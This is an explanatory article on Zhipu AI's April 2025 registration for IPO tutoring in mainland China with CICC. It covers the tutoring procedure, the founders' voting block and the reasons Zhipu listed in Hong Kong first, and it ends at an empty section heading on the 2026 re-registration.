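# Zhipu AI's April 2025 registration for a mainland Chinese stock listing, with CICC as adviser

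## Zhipu in early 2025 and how a mainland listing begins

Zhipu is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 14 April 2025 it registered for "tutoring" with the Beijing bureau of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national securities regulator. Tutoring is preparation supervised by a securities firm, and a company must complete it before applying for an initial public offering (IPO) in mainland China. Zhipu's tutor was the investment bank China International Capital Corporation (CICC). Zhipu first listed in Hong Kong, in January 2026, and registered again for mainland tutoring a month later.

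### Zhipu before the registration

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University's computer science department in 2019 and began work on large language models the next year, according to TechNode (2025). It became known for co-developing GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The conversational model ChatGLM came later, along with a version small enough to run on a single graphics processor. By early 2025 the company also had a productivity assistant called Qingyan, a model for writing code and models for handling images. It gives much of this work away, and Zhang (2025), in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, counted more than 50 open models with over 30 million downloads. On 15 April 2025, the day after the registration, Zhipu released another set of open models and priced its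 new reasoning model at one-thirtieth of the cost of R1, from its Chinese rival DeepSeek.

The press calls Zhipu and five other Chinese start-ups (Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI) the "six AI tigers". All six compete with much larger technology companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, was a student of Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie (Lv, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring*). Zhipu was the first of the six to take a formal step toward an IPO. At the time, in TechNode's view, competition from newcomers like DeepSeek was starting to divide the group.

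Lv counted 15 funding rounds between 2019 and April 2025. The private investors included Tencent, the payments company Ant Group, the venture capital firm HongShan, and Alibaba, which was also a competitor. Zhang reported that Zhipu announced a fundraising of 3 billion yuan (about $409 million) in 2024, which took its valuation above 20 billion yuan. In early 2025, it closed three state-backed rounds within weeks. Mo and Goh (2025) reported in *China's Zhipu AI takes initial steps to an IPO*, a Reuters article, that the Chengdu city government contributed 300 million yuan to the latest of these rounds.

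On 16 January 2025 the US Department of Commerce added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List, a register of organisations subject to additional export licence requirements. The rule took effect the day it appeared in the Federal Register (2025). The US government said the companies' research advanced China's military modernisation, but it gave this reason in a single sentence and cited no particular project or customer. Suppliers now need a licence to send the companies any item covered by US export rules, and officials start from a presumption that they will refuse it. The responsible committee, with members from several departments, can add a company to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

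Zhipu replied on WeChat that the decision had no factual basis. It said the decision would not significantly affect its business because it already had all the core technology it needed to develop models. That may well be true of its know-how, but it leaves open how the company would replace any foreign hardware it could no longer buy, which is where a licence requirement would hurt it. The effect on a share sale was less direct, since the rule restricts what suppliers may ship to Zhipu but does not ban owning its shares.

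### From private company to tutoring

Zhipu's registration was the third of nine steps toward a mainland listing. A company converts into a joint-stock company, signs a tutoring agreement, registers for tutoring, reports on its progress and passes a check called tutoring acceptance. It then applies to a stock exchange, goes through the exchange's review, obtains CSRC registration and issues shares.

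The steps from the agreement to the acceptance follow the CSRC's 2021 rules on the supervision of tutoring, the 27-article *首次公开发行股票并上市辅导监管规定*. Until then, each of the regulator's regional bureaus had supervised tutoring in its own way, within general principles, according to the CSRC's drafting note, *《首次公开发行股票并上市辅导监管规定》立法说明*. The CSRC issued a revised version on 15 March 2024 with *中国证券监督管理委员会公告〔2024〕2号* (2024). *全链条从严监管，旨在提升投资者获得感* (卫, 廖 and 陈, 2024), a note from the broker Huabao Securities, describes the revision as part of a package meant to tighten entry to the stock market. The deadlines below come from the 2021 version, and the revision may have changed some of them.

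Conversion comes first because a limited liability company, the usual form for a Chinese start-up, has no shares to sell to the public. The owners approve the conversion and adopt new articles of association, and the new legal form then appears in the public company register. The tutoring rules set no timetable for the conversion. Zhipu converted in March 2025, according to Lv, who linked the change to the plan for a public offering.

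The next four steps have fixed documents and, for the most part, fixed deadlines:

| Step | Who acts | Document | What becomes public | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tutoring agreement | Company and tutor | Signed contract | Nothing yet | No deadline |
| Tutoring registration | Tutor files; local CSRC bureau processes | Registration report | The report, both parties' names, date and status | Filing within 5 working days of signing; processing within 5 working days of a complete file |
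| Progress reports | Tutor | A report each quarter | The reports | Within 15 days of the quarter's end |
| Tutoring acceptance | Tutor submits; bureau checks | Completion letter | The tutor's closing report | 20 working days, not counting time for corrections |

Only a licensed sponsor, a securities firm permitted to recommend companies for listing, can act as tutor. At least two of the people it assigns must be sponsor representatives, bankers personally qualified for this work. The agreement lists the staff and the people they will teach, and it usually sets out the plan, the fees and the grounds for ending the contract.

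When it registers, the tutor gives the bureau the agreement, a statement that it has completed its internal approval of the project, and its staff's credentials. It also lists the company's directors, supervisors and senior managers, every shareholder with 5 percent or more, and the actual controller, the person or group able to direct the company in practice. The bureau where the company is located handles the file, which for Zhipu is the Beijing bureau. The registration report then appears on the CSRC's online platform, where reporters found Zhipu's.

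Such a report shows that a bank has approved the project internally and signed a contract. This is evidence of intent, but the commitment is fairly weak because either side can still withdraw. The bureau has checked that the file is complete but has not approved a listing, and the file is not required to include a share price or an offer size. When tutoring ends, under the CSRC's rules, the bureau assesses how well the tutor did its work and makes no substantive judgement on whether the company meets the conditions for listing.

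### What happens during tutoring

Tutoring involves both teaching and fixing problems at the company. The teaching is for the directors, supervisors and senior managers, the actual controller, and every shareholder with at least 5 percent. If an investment fund holds such a stake, the head of the firm that manages the fund must learn the material too. They study the law on issuing shares and running a listed company, their disclosure duties, their responsibility for promises made to investors, and the differences between the stock market boards. A plan may start with lectures from lawyers on company and securities law, spend a month on accounts and internal controls, and end with corporate governance and disclosure.

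The tutor looks for weaknesses in the company's governance, basic accounting and internal controls, and gets the company to correct them. Mo and Goh described CICC's task as preliminary due diligence on Zhipu's operations and finances, during which a sponsor forms a view of the company's eligibility. This description broadly fits the rules, but the view is the bank's own, and the bank has a stake in the outcome because the same firm normally goes on to sponsor the application.

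Tutoring lasts at least three months "in principle", counted from the day the bureau completes the registration to the day the tutor submits a full set of papers for acceptance. The bureau's 20 working days are added to this, so a company that registers in mid-April can expect to be free to apply in about August at the earliest. Its first progress report would be due by 15 July. A company can stay in tutoring for as long as its tutor keeps reporting. If the tutor misses the deadline for progress reports more than twice, the CSRC treats the registration as withdrawn. If the two sides end their agreement, the tutor must withdraw the registration within five working days. A company may change tutors without losing the time already completed, but the new firm must endorse the old one's work in writing and register again.

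For the acceptance, the tutor submits much more than it did at the start: audited accounts for three years and the latest part-year, a draft prospectus, its working papers, the minutes or resolution of its internal review committee, and preliminary opinions from the company's lawyers and accountants on problems that arose. Officials read the papers, visit the company, and interview its managers and core technical staff. They may also test the people being tutored on the securities market. If they find that the tutor has neglected its job, they can demand corrections, but only once. They end the process if the tutor has not finished within six months.

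The bureau can also issue the completion letter while it still sees problems in the tutor's work, but it then passes them on to the people who will review the listing application. The letter is valid for twelve months. A company that has not applied by then must repeat both tutoring and acceptance. One that switches boards within the twelve months needs extra teaching about the new board and a second acceptance. The three-month minimum does not apply to this extra teaching.

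### From the application to the first trade

With a valid letter, the company can apply to an exchange. From the moment of filing, the company, its actual controller, its directors and its sponsor are legally liable for the application, under the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第3号* (2024), a guideline on inspecting sponsors' work. The tutoring rules name milder sanctions for a tutor: an order to correct, a supervisory interview or a warning letter. Investors also get to read a prospectus at the application stage.

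The exchange examines whether the company meets the conditions for issuing and listing shares and whether it has disclosed enough. Its staff send questions, and the length of the review depends a good deal on the company's answers. The exchange then either forwards its opinion and the file to the CSRC or terminates the review, as the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's *深圳证券交易所股票发行上市审核规则（2024年修订）* (2024) sets out for that exchange. The CSRC decides whether to register the offering. Its *首次公开发行股票注册管理办法* (2023) makes this registration compulsory for initial offerings listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen. It is a different step from the tutoring registration at the start of the process. Once the offering is registered, the company and its underwriters set the price, sell the shares and publish the result, and trading can begin. Shares that trade in yuan on a mainland exchange are called A shares.

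Mainland China has three exchanges, and they serve different companies. Shanghai and Shenzhen each run a main board for large, established businesses with stable earnings. In 2024 both raised their profit thresholds, and one main-board standard now requires 200 million yuan of net profit over three years, up from 150 million, according to *顺势而为*, a law firm's summary by 邢 and 狄. Shenzhen also has ChiNext, for growing, innovative companies, including those that bring new technology into traditional industries. The Beijing exchange is the smallest, with 311 of the 5,517 listed companies that had published 2025 accounts by the end of April 2026, according to the CSRC's *上市公司2025年年度财务报告会计监管报告* (2026). Its applicants must first reach the "innovation" tier of the New Third Board, a national over-the-counter market, according to GMT8 Press' *Many newly-listed companies on the New Third Board have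 completed the registration* (2026). The obvious choice for a company like Zhipu is Shanghai's second board, the STAR Market, which had 608 companies in the same count. It is for businesses built on their own core technology, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所科创板企业发行上市申报及推荐暂行规定（2024年4月修订）* (2024) lists artificial intelligence among the eligible fields. In April 2025 an applicant also had to meet one of the board's listing standards. The CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, told a forum in June 2026 that the regulator would extend the fifth of these standards to the AI sector, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026).

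## What Zhipu and CICC filed in April 2025

CICC's filing for Zhipu included a work plan ending in October 2025 and a description of who controls the company. Zhipu had not yet chosen an exchange, and any date for an IPO was an estimate.

### The dates and the work plan

When Zhipu became a joint-stock company, the 47 owners of the former limited liability company exchanged its net assets for 36,224,375 shares in the new company, with 31 January 2025 as the date of contribution, according to Zhipu's articles of association (June 2026). Chang and Li's *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO* describes the March conversion as a change from a foreign-invested limited liability company to a foreign-invested joint-stock company.

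Zhipu and CICC signed the tutoring agreement on 31 March, and the registration followed on Monday 14 April. The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek's success*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post, said Zhipu submitted its documents that Monday, but that was more likely the day the Beijing bureau finished processing them. Under the 2021 deadlines, CICC had until 8 April to file (4 April was a public holiday), so documents that arrived on the 14th would have been late. The bureau then had until 15 April to process them. Lv found the documents on the CSRC's platform on 15 April, and Trivium China's *Zhipu AI prepares for China's first LLM startup IPO* (2025) gives the same date for the disclosure.

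The registration report is a standard form. CICC completed one for another Beijing software company, 北京星辰天合科技, after signing an agreement with it in January 2022. The form starts with the company's details, including its registered capital and controlling shareholder, then names the tutor, law firm and accountants. It ends with a work plan that gives the period, subject, method and staff for each phase. The first phase for that client ran from January to April 2022 and was a general investigation. CICC planned to examine the company's accounts, internal controls, business, and any competition or dealings with related parties, and to find out how much securities law its directors and managers already knew.

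Zhipu's plan probably started in much the same way. Chang and Li called its last phase, from August to October 2025, the period of "formal IPO guidance", but tutoring had already begun with the registration in April, and the first months counted toward the three-month minimum.

The April filing listed no weaknesses at Zhipu, because finding them was part of the tutoring to come. CICC was to describe them in its progress reports, the second of which was due by 15 October if tutoring was still under way.

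### Which exchange, and how soon

The Star reported that Zhipu did not specify which exchange it was aiming for. It may not have needed to name one, since the company and tutoring details in CICC's 2022 report include no field for a target board. The choice of exchange starts to matter at tutoring acceptance.

Some coverage nevertheless named the Beijing Stock Exchange, perhaps confusing it with the CSRC's Beijing bureau, which handled the filing. The exchange would have been an odd choice because it only lists companies from the New Third Board. Zhipu had been a limited liability company until March, so it had no shares to trade on that board.

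Later accounts name the STAR Market. Zhipu's stated plan in 2026 was to apply to Shanghai's "Sci-Tech Board", another name for the STAR Market, according to headlines collected in Stockopedia's *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Share News*. Zhipu may well have had the same board in mind a year earlier, but the April filing is not evidence of that.

Reporters also disagreed about the year of the IPO. Bloomberg Law's *Alibaba-Backed AI Startup Zhipu Targets IPO as Soon as 2025* (2025) said Zhipu would apply by October and might list before the end of the year. The Star gave the same October date but expected the IPO in 2026 at the earliest. Chang and Li thought the application could come by the end of 2025. Only the October date comes from the filing, and it is when CICC planned to finish its preparation.

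The 2026 estimate was more realistic. CICC had planned tutoring work into October, though it could in theory have finished sooner. To list in 2025, Zhipu would then have had two months to get from tutoring acceptance to selling its shares. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong first, and in July 2026 it announced in its *Clarification Announcement* (2026) that the tutoring for its mainland offering was complete.

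TechNode called Zhipu the first of the six AI tigers to pursue a listing, as did Chang and Li. That claim is fairly safe for formal steps on the mainland, where tutoring registrations are public. Trivium China went further and wrote that Zhipu would be the first large language model start-up to go public in China. In April 2025 that was a forecast, as Zhipu had not yet applied to any exchange and a rival could still have listed first.

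### How Tang and Liu control 37 percent of the votes

According to the filing, Zhipu had no controlling shareholder but had two actual controllers, Tang Jie and Liu Debing. Tang is the founder and chief scientist. Liu is the chairman and was previously deputy director of a big data research centre at Tsinghua, Lv reported. The Star called them "controlling shareholders", which is a different legal term.

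Under Chinese company law, a controlling shareholder owns more than half of a company, or owns less but has enough votes to have a major influence on shareholders' decisions. An actual controller may instead have control through agreements with other shareholders. Tang directly owned only 7.4081 percent of Zhipu and Liu 0.2554 percent, but they and the parties acting in concert with them had 36.9647 percent of the votes.

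Zhipu has no special class of founders' shares with extra votes. The articles of association give each ordinary share one vote, and eight of the stakes in their list of founding shareholders add up to exactly the figure in the filing:

| Holder | Stake (%) | Running total (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tang Jie, founder | 7.4081 | 7.4081 |
| Liu Debing, chairman | 0.2554 | 7.6635 |
| Lianpai, partnership | 9.6335 | 17.2970 |
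| Zhideng, partnership | 7.5077 | 24.8047 |
| Huihui, partnership | 10.8994 | 35.7041 |
| Li Juanzi, co-founder | 0.9297 | 36.6338 |
| Xu Bin, individual shareholder | 0.2206 | 36.8544 |
| Zhang Peng, chief executive | 0.1103 | 36.9647 |

Most of the votes come from the three limited partnerships. In a limited partnership, a managing partner makes the decisions and the other partners mainly have a financial interest. Zhipu's articles let the managing partner, or someone the partner appoints, represent the partnership at shareholders' meetings. That person can therefore vote shares whose value largely belongs to other people. Zhideng and Huihui appear to hold the employees' shares, because their combined holding matches the employee share plan listed in Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*, a page of shareholder data under Zhipu's English name at the time.

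Chang and Li reported that Liu controlled about 17.3966 percent of the votes through "a shareholding platform". That figure appears to include two platforms, because Liu's own 0.2554 percent plus the stakes of Lianpai and Zhideng adds up to 17.3966 percent. Tang's shares bring the total to 24.8047 percent. Huihui, Li, Xu and Zhang account for the remaining 12.16 percentage points.

The sum alone does not prove who belonged to the block, because many combinations of the 47 founding shareholders could produce a similar total. Better evidence comes from 8 January 2026, the day of the Hong Kong listing, when Tang, Liu, Li, Zhang and Xu each disclosed an interest in the same 123,042,373 shares, according to the financial data site etnet.

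Changes to the share capital, the articles or the form of the company need two thirds of the votes at the meeting, so a 37 percent block is enough to veto them. Ordinary decisions, such as appointing a director, need more than half of the votes present, so the block is enough to pass them alone when turnout is below about 74 percent.

The group contained no controlling shareholder, despite its strength. CICC's 2022 client had one, who directly owned only 14.4602 percent and held 27.2781 percent together with three parties acting in concert. The agreements probably explain the difference. Those three parties had to follow the main shareholder's opinion, whereas Zhipu's filing presented Tang and Liu as joint controllers.

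Chang and Li wrote that Zhipu's dispersed ownership and joint control appeal to institutional investors and support good governance. An outside investor could reasonably be less enthusiastic, because Tang and Liu together directly owned less than 8 percent of the company but led a block with nearly five times as many votes.

### The outside shareholders

Reports on the filing also mention Alibaba, Tencent, Ant Group and other well-known investors, but those names do not come from the registration report. The Star took its list from the corporate database Tianyancha and company announcements. Lv named investors from Zhipu's earlier funding rounds. The tutoring rules require a tutor to list only shareholders with 5 percent or more. In the articles, Tang and the three partnerships met that threshold, but no outside investor did under a single name.

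The articles do record the outside stakes, often under the name of a fund or subsidiary. These are the larger and better-known ones at the time of the conversion:

| Investor | Registered holder | Stake (%) | Named in press reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legend Capital | Two Suzhou Junlian funds | 4.9725 | Yes |
| Meituan | Tianjin Sankuai | 4.7530 | Yes |
| Ant Group | Shanghai Yunya, Shanghai Feiya | 4.4403 | Yes |
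| Tsinghua Control Technology Transfer | Same | 4.2884 | No |
| Capital Today | Trend Mega | 3.1332 | Yes |
| Qiming Venture Partners | Two Qiming funds | 2.7658 | Yes |
| Zhongguancun Science City | A growth fund | 2.2808 | Yes |
| Tencent | Guangxi Tencent Venture Capital | 1.9182 | Yes |
| Daxing district, Beijing | An industrial development fund | 1.3685 | No |
| Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund | Same | 1.2839 | Yes |
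| HongShan | A Xiamen fund | 1.0554 | Yes |
| Alibaba | No entry under its name | Unknown | Yes |

Ant's two companies do not carry its name either. Their combined holding, multiplied by ten to account for a later share split, equals the 16,084,740 shares that Simply Wall St lists for Ant at the Hong Kong listing. Alibaba is harder to trace. The South China Morning Post named it as an investor and is unlikely to be wrong, since Alibaba owns the newspaper. Alibaba may have invested through a company with an unfamiliar name.

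The three Beijing government funds in the table together held 4.93 percent. Zhipu also received public money from outside Beijing. Chang and Li reported that in March 2025 it raised 1 billion yuan from investors that included two state-backed Hangzhou companies, and Mo and Goh described the later investment from Chengdu. Neither the Hangzhou companies nor a Chengdu fund is among the founding shareholders, who received their shares based on the January contribution. The control figures in the April filing match the founding list to four decimal places, so CICC evidently calculated them without any new shares for these investors.

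### What had changed by the Hong Kong listing

Zhipu issued its Hong Kong prospectus on 30 December 2025 and listed nine days later. By then, Tang's direct stake had fallen from 7.41 to 6.10 percent, according to Simply Wall St's figures, although Tang had apparently sold no shares. Zhipu had split each share into ten, and Tang's 26,835,330 shares at the listing were exactly ten times the number in the founding list.

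The percentage fell because Zhipu issued new shares to other investors. Adjusted for the split, the company had 362.2 million shares at its conversion, 402.8 million just before the Hong Kong offering and 440.2 million after it. Ant's stake fell from 4.44 to 3.65 percent and Meituan's from 4.75 to 3.91 percent, also without any change in their split-adjusted holdings.

The same eight holders now had 30.22 percent of the company, down from 36.96 percent. Nearly all of the decline came from dilution, though Lianpai's holding also fell by 858,400 shares, or about 0.2 percent of the company. With less than a third of all votes, the block could no longer veto a major change on its own if every shareholder voted, but it still could at any meeting with turnout below about 90 percent.

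The disclosures on etnet can give the opposite impression because they put the block at 54.80 percent, which is its share of the unlisted stock alone. Those 123 million shares were 27.95 percent of the whole company. The block's other 10 million shares had probably become H shares, the class that trades in Hong Kong.

Liu's position within the block seems to have grown. etnet's *Company Information* lists Liu with an interest in 91,640,723 unlisted shares at the listing, or 20.82 percent of the company, up from 17.40 percent in the April filing. Liu's personal shares and those of Lianpai and Zhideng fall short of that number. Adding Huihui's shares and subtracting the 10 million probable H shares gives the exact figure, which suggests that Liu controlled all three partnerships by January 2026. Tang was still the largest individual shareholder in the block but does not appear on etnet's list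 of board members.

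## Why Zhipu listed in Hong Kong first

Zhipu applied to list in Hong Kong less than three months after it registered for tutoring on the mainland. Hong Kong had rules written for technology companies with heavy losses, and a listing there was likely to raise money sooner. The dates make it unlikely that Zhipu made the move because the CSRC had quietly turned down the mainland plan, as some commentators think it had.

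### The move to Hong Kong

Zhipu was still vague in public about its listing plans on 2 July 2025, when zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost that its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had said the timing would depend on market conditions. The company was also still raising money privately. On 3 July, Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) reported a new investment of 1 billion yuan. By zhangxinyue's count, Zhipu had raised more than 3 billion yuan of state capital since March.

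That same day, 3 July, Zhipu filed with the CSRC for clearance to list in Hong Kong. Mainland companies need this clearance to list anywhere outside the mainland and must file for it within three working days of applying to the other exchange, so Zhipu had probably applied in Hong Kong earlier that week. It could apply confidentially because Hong Kong allows this for specialist technology companies.

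The first public sign came on 11 July, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (2025) cited unnamed people who said the company was considering Hong Kong instead of the mainland and might raise about $300 million. The CSRC had received the paperwork eight days earlier. Either Bloomberg's sources were slightly out of date or Zhipu still regarded the choice as open.

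The CSRC completed the clearance on 15 December, after 165 days. This was fairly quick, as companies cleared in the first quarter of 2025 waited an average of 253 days, according to CSRC data compiled by the law firm Han Kun. The CSRC coordinates the process with other bodies, such as the internet regulator and the industry ministry.

On 19 December Zhipu published its hearing documents, a nearly complete draft of the prospectus. In an announcement that day under its English name, Knowledge Atlas, the company named the banks running the sale and warned that the exchange could still reject the application. It published the final prospectus on 30 December, and trading began on 8 January 2026.

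### The offering

Zhipu sold 37,419,500 new H shares at HK$116.20 each, which raised about HK$4.35 billion ($560 million) before costs. This was nearly twice the amount in Bloomberg's July report. On 4 February the underwriters fully exercised their over-allotment option, a right to call for extra shares at the offer price. The extra 5,612,900 shares brought the total to about HK$5 billion.

Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) put the company's value at HK$51.8 billion including the extra shares, or about HK$51.2 billion without them. Zhipu planned to spend roughly 70 percent of the proceeds on research and development.

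CICC's Hong Kong arm was the listing's only sponsor, so Zhipu kept the same banking group when it changed markets. Much of what CICC had learned about the company since the spring was presumably useful for both listings, and CICC had no obvious reason to oppose the change.

Deep News' *What If KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Had Listed on the STAR Market*, a commentary from two days after the listing, reported that the share offering was oversubscribed 1,164 times. In Hong Kong, such figures normally refer only to the small part of an offering reserved for the public. The shares closed their first day at HK$131.50, up 13.17 percent.

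CICC's Hong Kong arm bought 722,600 shares on the first day of trading to support the price, paying between HK$116.10 and HK$116.20, according to a later announcement by Knowledge Atlas. The shares had therefore fallen to the offer price, or just below it, at some point that day. They recovered quickly and closed higher, and on 2 February the bank resold the last of the shares it had bought to support the price, at HK$246.40.

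### Did the CSRC silently reject the mainland plan?

Deep News wrote that Zhipu had received no feedback, opinions or inquiries from the CSRC about its mainland listing. It called this a "silent rejection" and a significant factor in the move to Hong Kong.

However, a company in tutoring could hear nothing from the CSRC for months and still be on schedule. Zhipu had not yet applied to list on the mainland, so the CSRC had no application to question or reject.

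The order of events is an even bigger problem for the theory. When Zhipu filed for Hong Kong on 3 July, its tutoring had lasted 80 days, less than the normal three-month minimum. CICC's first progress report was not due until 15 July, and its plan ran to October. Any silence after 3 July could not have caused the decision to apply in Hong Kong, though it could have discouraged Zhipu from pursuing both listings at once.

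Officials could still have discouraged Zhipu or CICC in private without leaving a public trace, though Deep News does not report that they did. The CSRC cleared the Hong Kong listing in December, so it was willing to let Zhipu sell shares to the public somewhere. It might still have refused to register a mainland offering, which involves a different review with different conditions. Zhipu evidently still thought a mainland listing was possible, since it registered for tutoring again in February 2026.

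### Losses and cash

Deep News had a better argument about Zhipu's finances, which it thought would have caused trouble in a mainland review. The company's revenue was growing fast, but its losses were growing faster:

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Research and development (million yuan) | Net loss (million yuan) | Loss per yuan of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 57.4 | 84.4 | 143.7 | 2.5 |
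| 2023 | 124.5 | 528.9 | 788.0 | 6.3 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,195.4 | 2,958.0 | 9.5 |
| First half of 2025 | 190.9 | 1,594.7 | 2,357.9 | 12.4 |

Some of the loss required no cash. Earlier investors had the right to make Zhipu buy back their shares, and the accounts treated this as a debt that grew over time. That growth added 429 million yuan to the loss in the first half of 2025. Excluding this and some other items, mainly employee share awards, the half-year loss was 1,752 million yuan, still more than nine times revenue.

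The ratio of losses to revenue improved later. Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* gives 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan and an adjusted loss of 3.18 billion yuan, a little over four times revenue. Its figures put the 2024 multiple at about seven. But nobody reviewing an application in mid-2025 would have had the full-year numbers.

Zhipu spent 1.145 billion yuan on computing services in the first half of 2025, almost 72 percent of its research and development expenses. According to a brokerage analyst cited by Deep News, mainland accounting rules require a company to count rented computing power as an immediate expense, whereas a drug company can record some clinical trial costs as an asset. Deep News suggested that Hong Kong's more flexible treatment of research spending helped to attract Zhipu. This is unconvincing, because Zhipu also charged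 the computing costs against profit in its Hong Kong accounts, as part of the 1,594.7 million yuan in the table.

The argument about cash is stronger, but Deep News overstated it. Zhipu had 2.55 billion yuan in cash at the end of June 2025 and was spending about 327 million a month on daily operations, equipment and leases, so the cash alone would have lasted about eight months. Deep News concluded that Zhipu could not have sustained a long mainland review.

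But counting short-term investments and available bank credit as well as cash, Zhipu had 8.94 billion yuan by the end of October, enough for about 27 months at the same rate. The real margin was smaller, because Zhipu would have to repay any bank loans and its monthly use of cash had risen by two thirds since 2024. Even so, the company could probably have waited for a mainland listing, but it would have needed more borrowing or private fundraising, some of which a quick IPO avoided.

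An IPO also improved Zhipu's balance sheet. The company's liabilities exceeded its assets by 6.15 billion yuan in June 2025, largely because of investors' buyback rights. Those rights ended with the Hong Kong listing, and Zhipu expected its net assets to become positive as a result. This was a good reason to list soon, though a mainland listing might have had much the same effect.

### The rules for loss-making companies

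The STAR Market accepts loss-making companies, but its rules were a poor fit for Zhipu in 2025. The best-known route is the board's fifth listing standard. Deep News summarised its requirements as an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan, a large potential market, some results to date, and approval from the relevant state departments for the applicant's main business or products.

Zhipu would easily have met the first condition, since investors had valued it at more than 20 billion yuan in 2024. The state approval condition was more of a problem. It makes sense for companies developing medicines, which go through official trials and approvals, but Zhipu said in its Hong Kong application that its models and agents had not required any regulatory approval.

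The fifth standard had also been out of use for some time. The CSRC slowed IPOs in August 2023 and did not announce until June 2025 that loss-making companies could apply under the standard again. Zhipu applied in Hong Kong within weeks of that announcement, before anyone could know how reviewers would treat an AI developer. This caution was reasonable, since a year later the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, still described the standard's extension to AI as a future step.

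Zhipu had another possible route, which Deep News did not discuss. The STAR Market's fourth standard has no profit test and requires an expected market value of at least 3 billion yuan and revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the latest year. Zhipu's 2024 revenue of 312.4 million yuan was just enough, so the listing standards did not exclude it. But meeting a standard does not guarantee approval, and reviewers would still have asked how a business losing more than nine yuan for each yuan of revenue could keep operating.

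Hong Kong's ordinary listing rules would have been no easier to meet. The exchange's main board has three financial tests, and the only one open to a company without profits or positive cash flow requires revenue of HK$500 million in the latest year. Zhipu's 2024 revenue was worth about HK$340 million.

Zhipu instead used Chapter 18C, a set of rules for "specialist technology" companies, because it said it could not meet any of the ordinary tests. Chapter 18C lists artificial intelligence as an eligible field. A company that already sells its products needs revenue of HK$250 million, which Zhipu had, and a minimum market value far below what its investors had already paid. Han Kun counted only six companies that had filed a prospectus under the chapter by the end of March 2025.

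In its statement about Chapter 18C, Zhipu explained which Hong Kong rules it used, but not why it chose Hong Kong over Shanghai. The comparison above suggests that it did so because it fitted an existing category in Hong Kong, whereas in Shanghai it would have depended on a narrow revenue margin or on a standard that reviewers had not yet adapted to AI.

### Speed

Deep News compared the 20 days from Zhipu's Hong Kong hearing to its first day of trading with an average STAR Market review of more than 18 months. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 20 days cover only the end of the Hong Kong process, while the 18 months run from when an application is accepted to the listing committee's hearing. Deep News also gave no source for the average.

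A fairer starting point is 3 July, when Zhipu filed with the CSRC. Hong Kong trading began 189 days later, just over six months. On the mainland, tutoring alone was due to last until October, and an 18-month wait after that would have put the hearing in spring 2027 at the earliest. Even a much faster review of six months would have put the listing in the second quarter of 2026 or later, so Hong Kong was quicker on almost any reasonable assumption.

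The Hong Kong market was also doing well, which fits Zhang Peng's remark about market conditions. According to Han Kun, fifteen mainland businesses listed there in the first quarter of 2025 and raised an average of HK$1.03 billion, up from HK$767 million in 2024. Zhipu would raise more than four times the first-quarter average.

### Foreign and small investors

In a press release from Cyberport, a government-backed technology hub in Hong Kong where Zhipu had set up in 2025, Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, thanked the hub for helping the company reach global capital and leading talent more efficiently. Chairmen usually make such remarks at a listing, and Liu was thanking a host. But Hong Kong does offer companies more access to foreign money than the mainland market, and Deep News also argued that international investors were more used to valuing AI companies with large losses.

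The IPO did not give Zhipu access to US investors, the largest group of investors in AI. Zhipu offered no shares to US persons because a US rule that took effect in January 2025 restricts American investment in certain Chinese technology companies.

Deep News also pointed to Zhipu's growing sales abroad, which it said had risen from 0.5 percent of revenue in 2024 to 11.1 percent in the first half of 2025. Those percentages refer only to the part of the business that installs models on customers' own systems. Zhipu earned 17.9 million yuan from such work in Southeast Asia in that half-year, about 9 percent of its total revenue, and most of its business was still on the mainland.

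Small investors could buy shares more easily in Hong Kong. To buy shares in a company listed under the STAR Market's fifth standard, an individual needs 500,000 yuan in assets and two years of investment experience, and must sign a separate risk statement. In Hong Kong, the shares traded in lots of 100, according to HKEX's listing notice for Knowledge Atlas, so the smallest purchase cost HK$11,620 at the offer price. Deep News thought the mainland restrictions would have weakened demand and perhaps lowered the price. That is hard to test, since mainland investors might also have paid extra for the first AI model developer on their market.

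### The race with MiniMax

MiniMax, another of the six AI tigers, listed in Hong Kong on 9 January, one day after Zhipu. Deep News argued that a company staying with the slower STAR Market would have lost the publicity of being the world's first listed developer of large models. That publicity probably mattered more for the exact date than for the choice of market. Zhipu had already applied in Hong Kong by early July, and the company has not publicly linked that decision to MiniMax.

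Zhipu gained attention by listing first, but MiniMax reached a higher valuation. MiniMax's shares rose 109 percent on their first day of trading, taking its value above HK$100 billion. Zhipu's shares rose 20 percent the same day, possibly helped by excitement about MiniMax, bringing its value to HK$69.8 billion. MiniMax was the smaller business, with 2024 revenue of 208 million yuan, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). Its revenue rose to 539 million yuan in 2025, still well below Zhipu's.

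Listing in Hong Kong also left Zhipu able to pursue a mainland listing later. It remained a mainland joint-stock company, and 224.5 million of its shares, or 51 percent, were unlisted after the IPO. Those shares could become A shares if the company later listed in Shanghai.

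## How the mainland plan was registered again in 2026

The April 2025 registration stayed open while Zhipu listed in Hong Kong. In February 2026 Zhipu withdrew it and registered again, naming the STAR Market as its target and adding a second tutor alongside CICC. Zhipu completed the tutoring by early July but had issued no A shares by the end of November.

### The second registration

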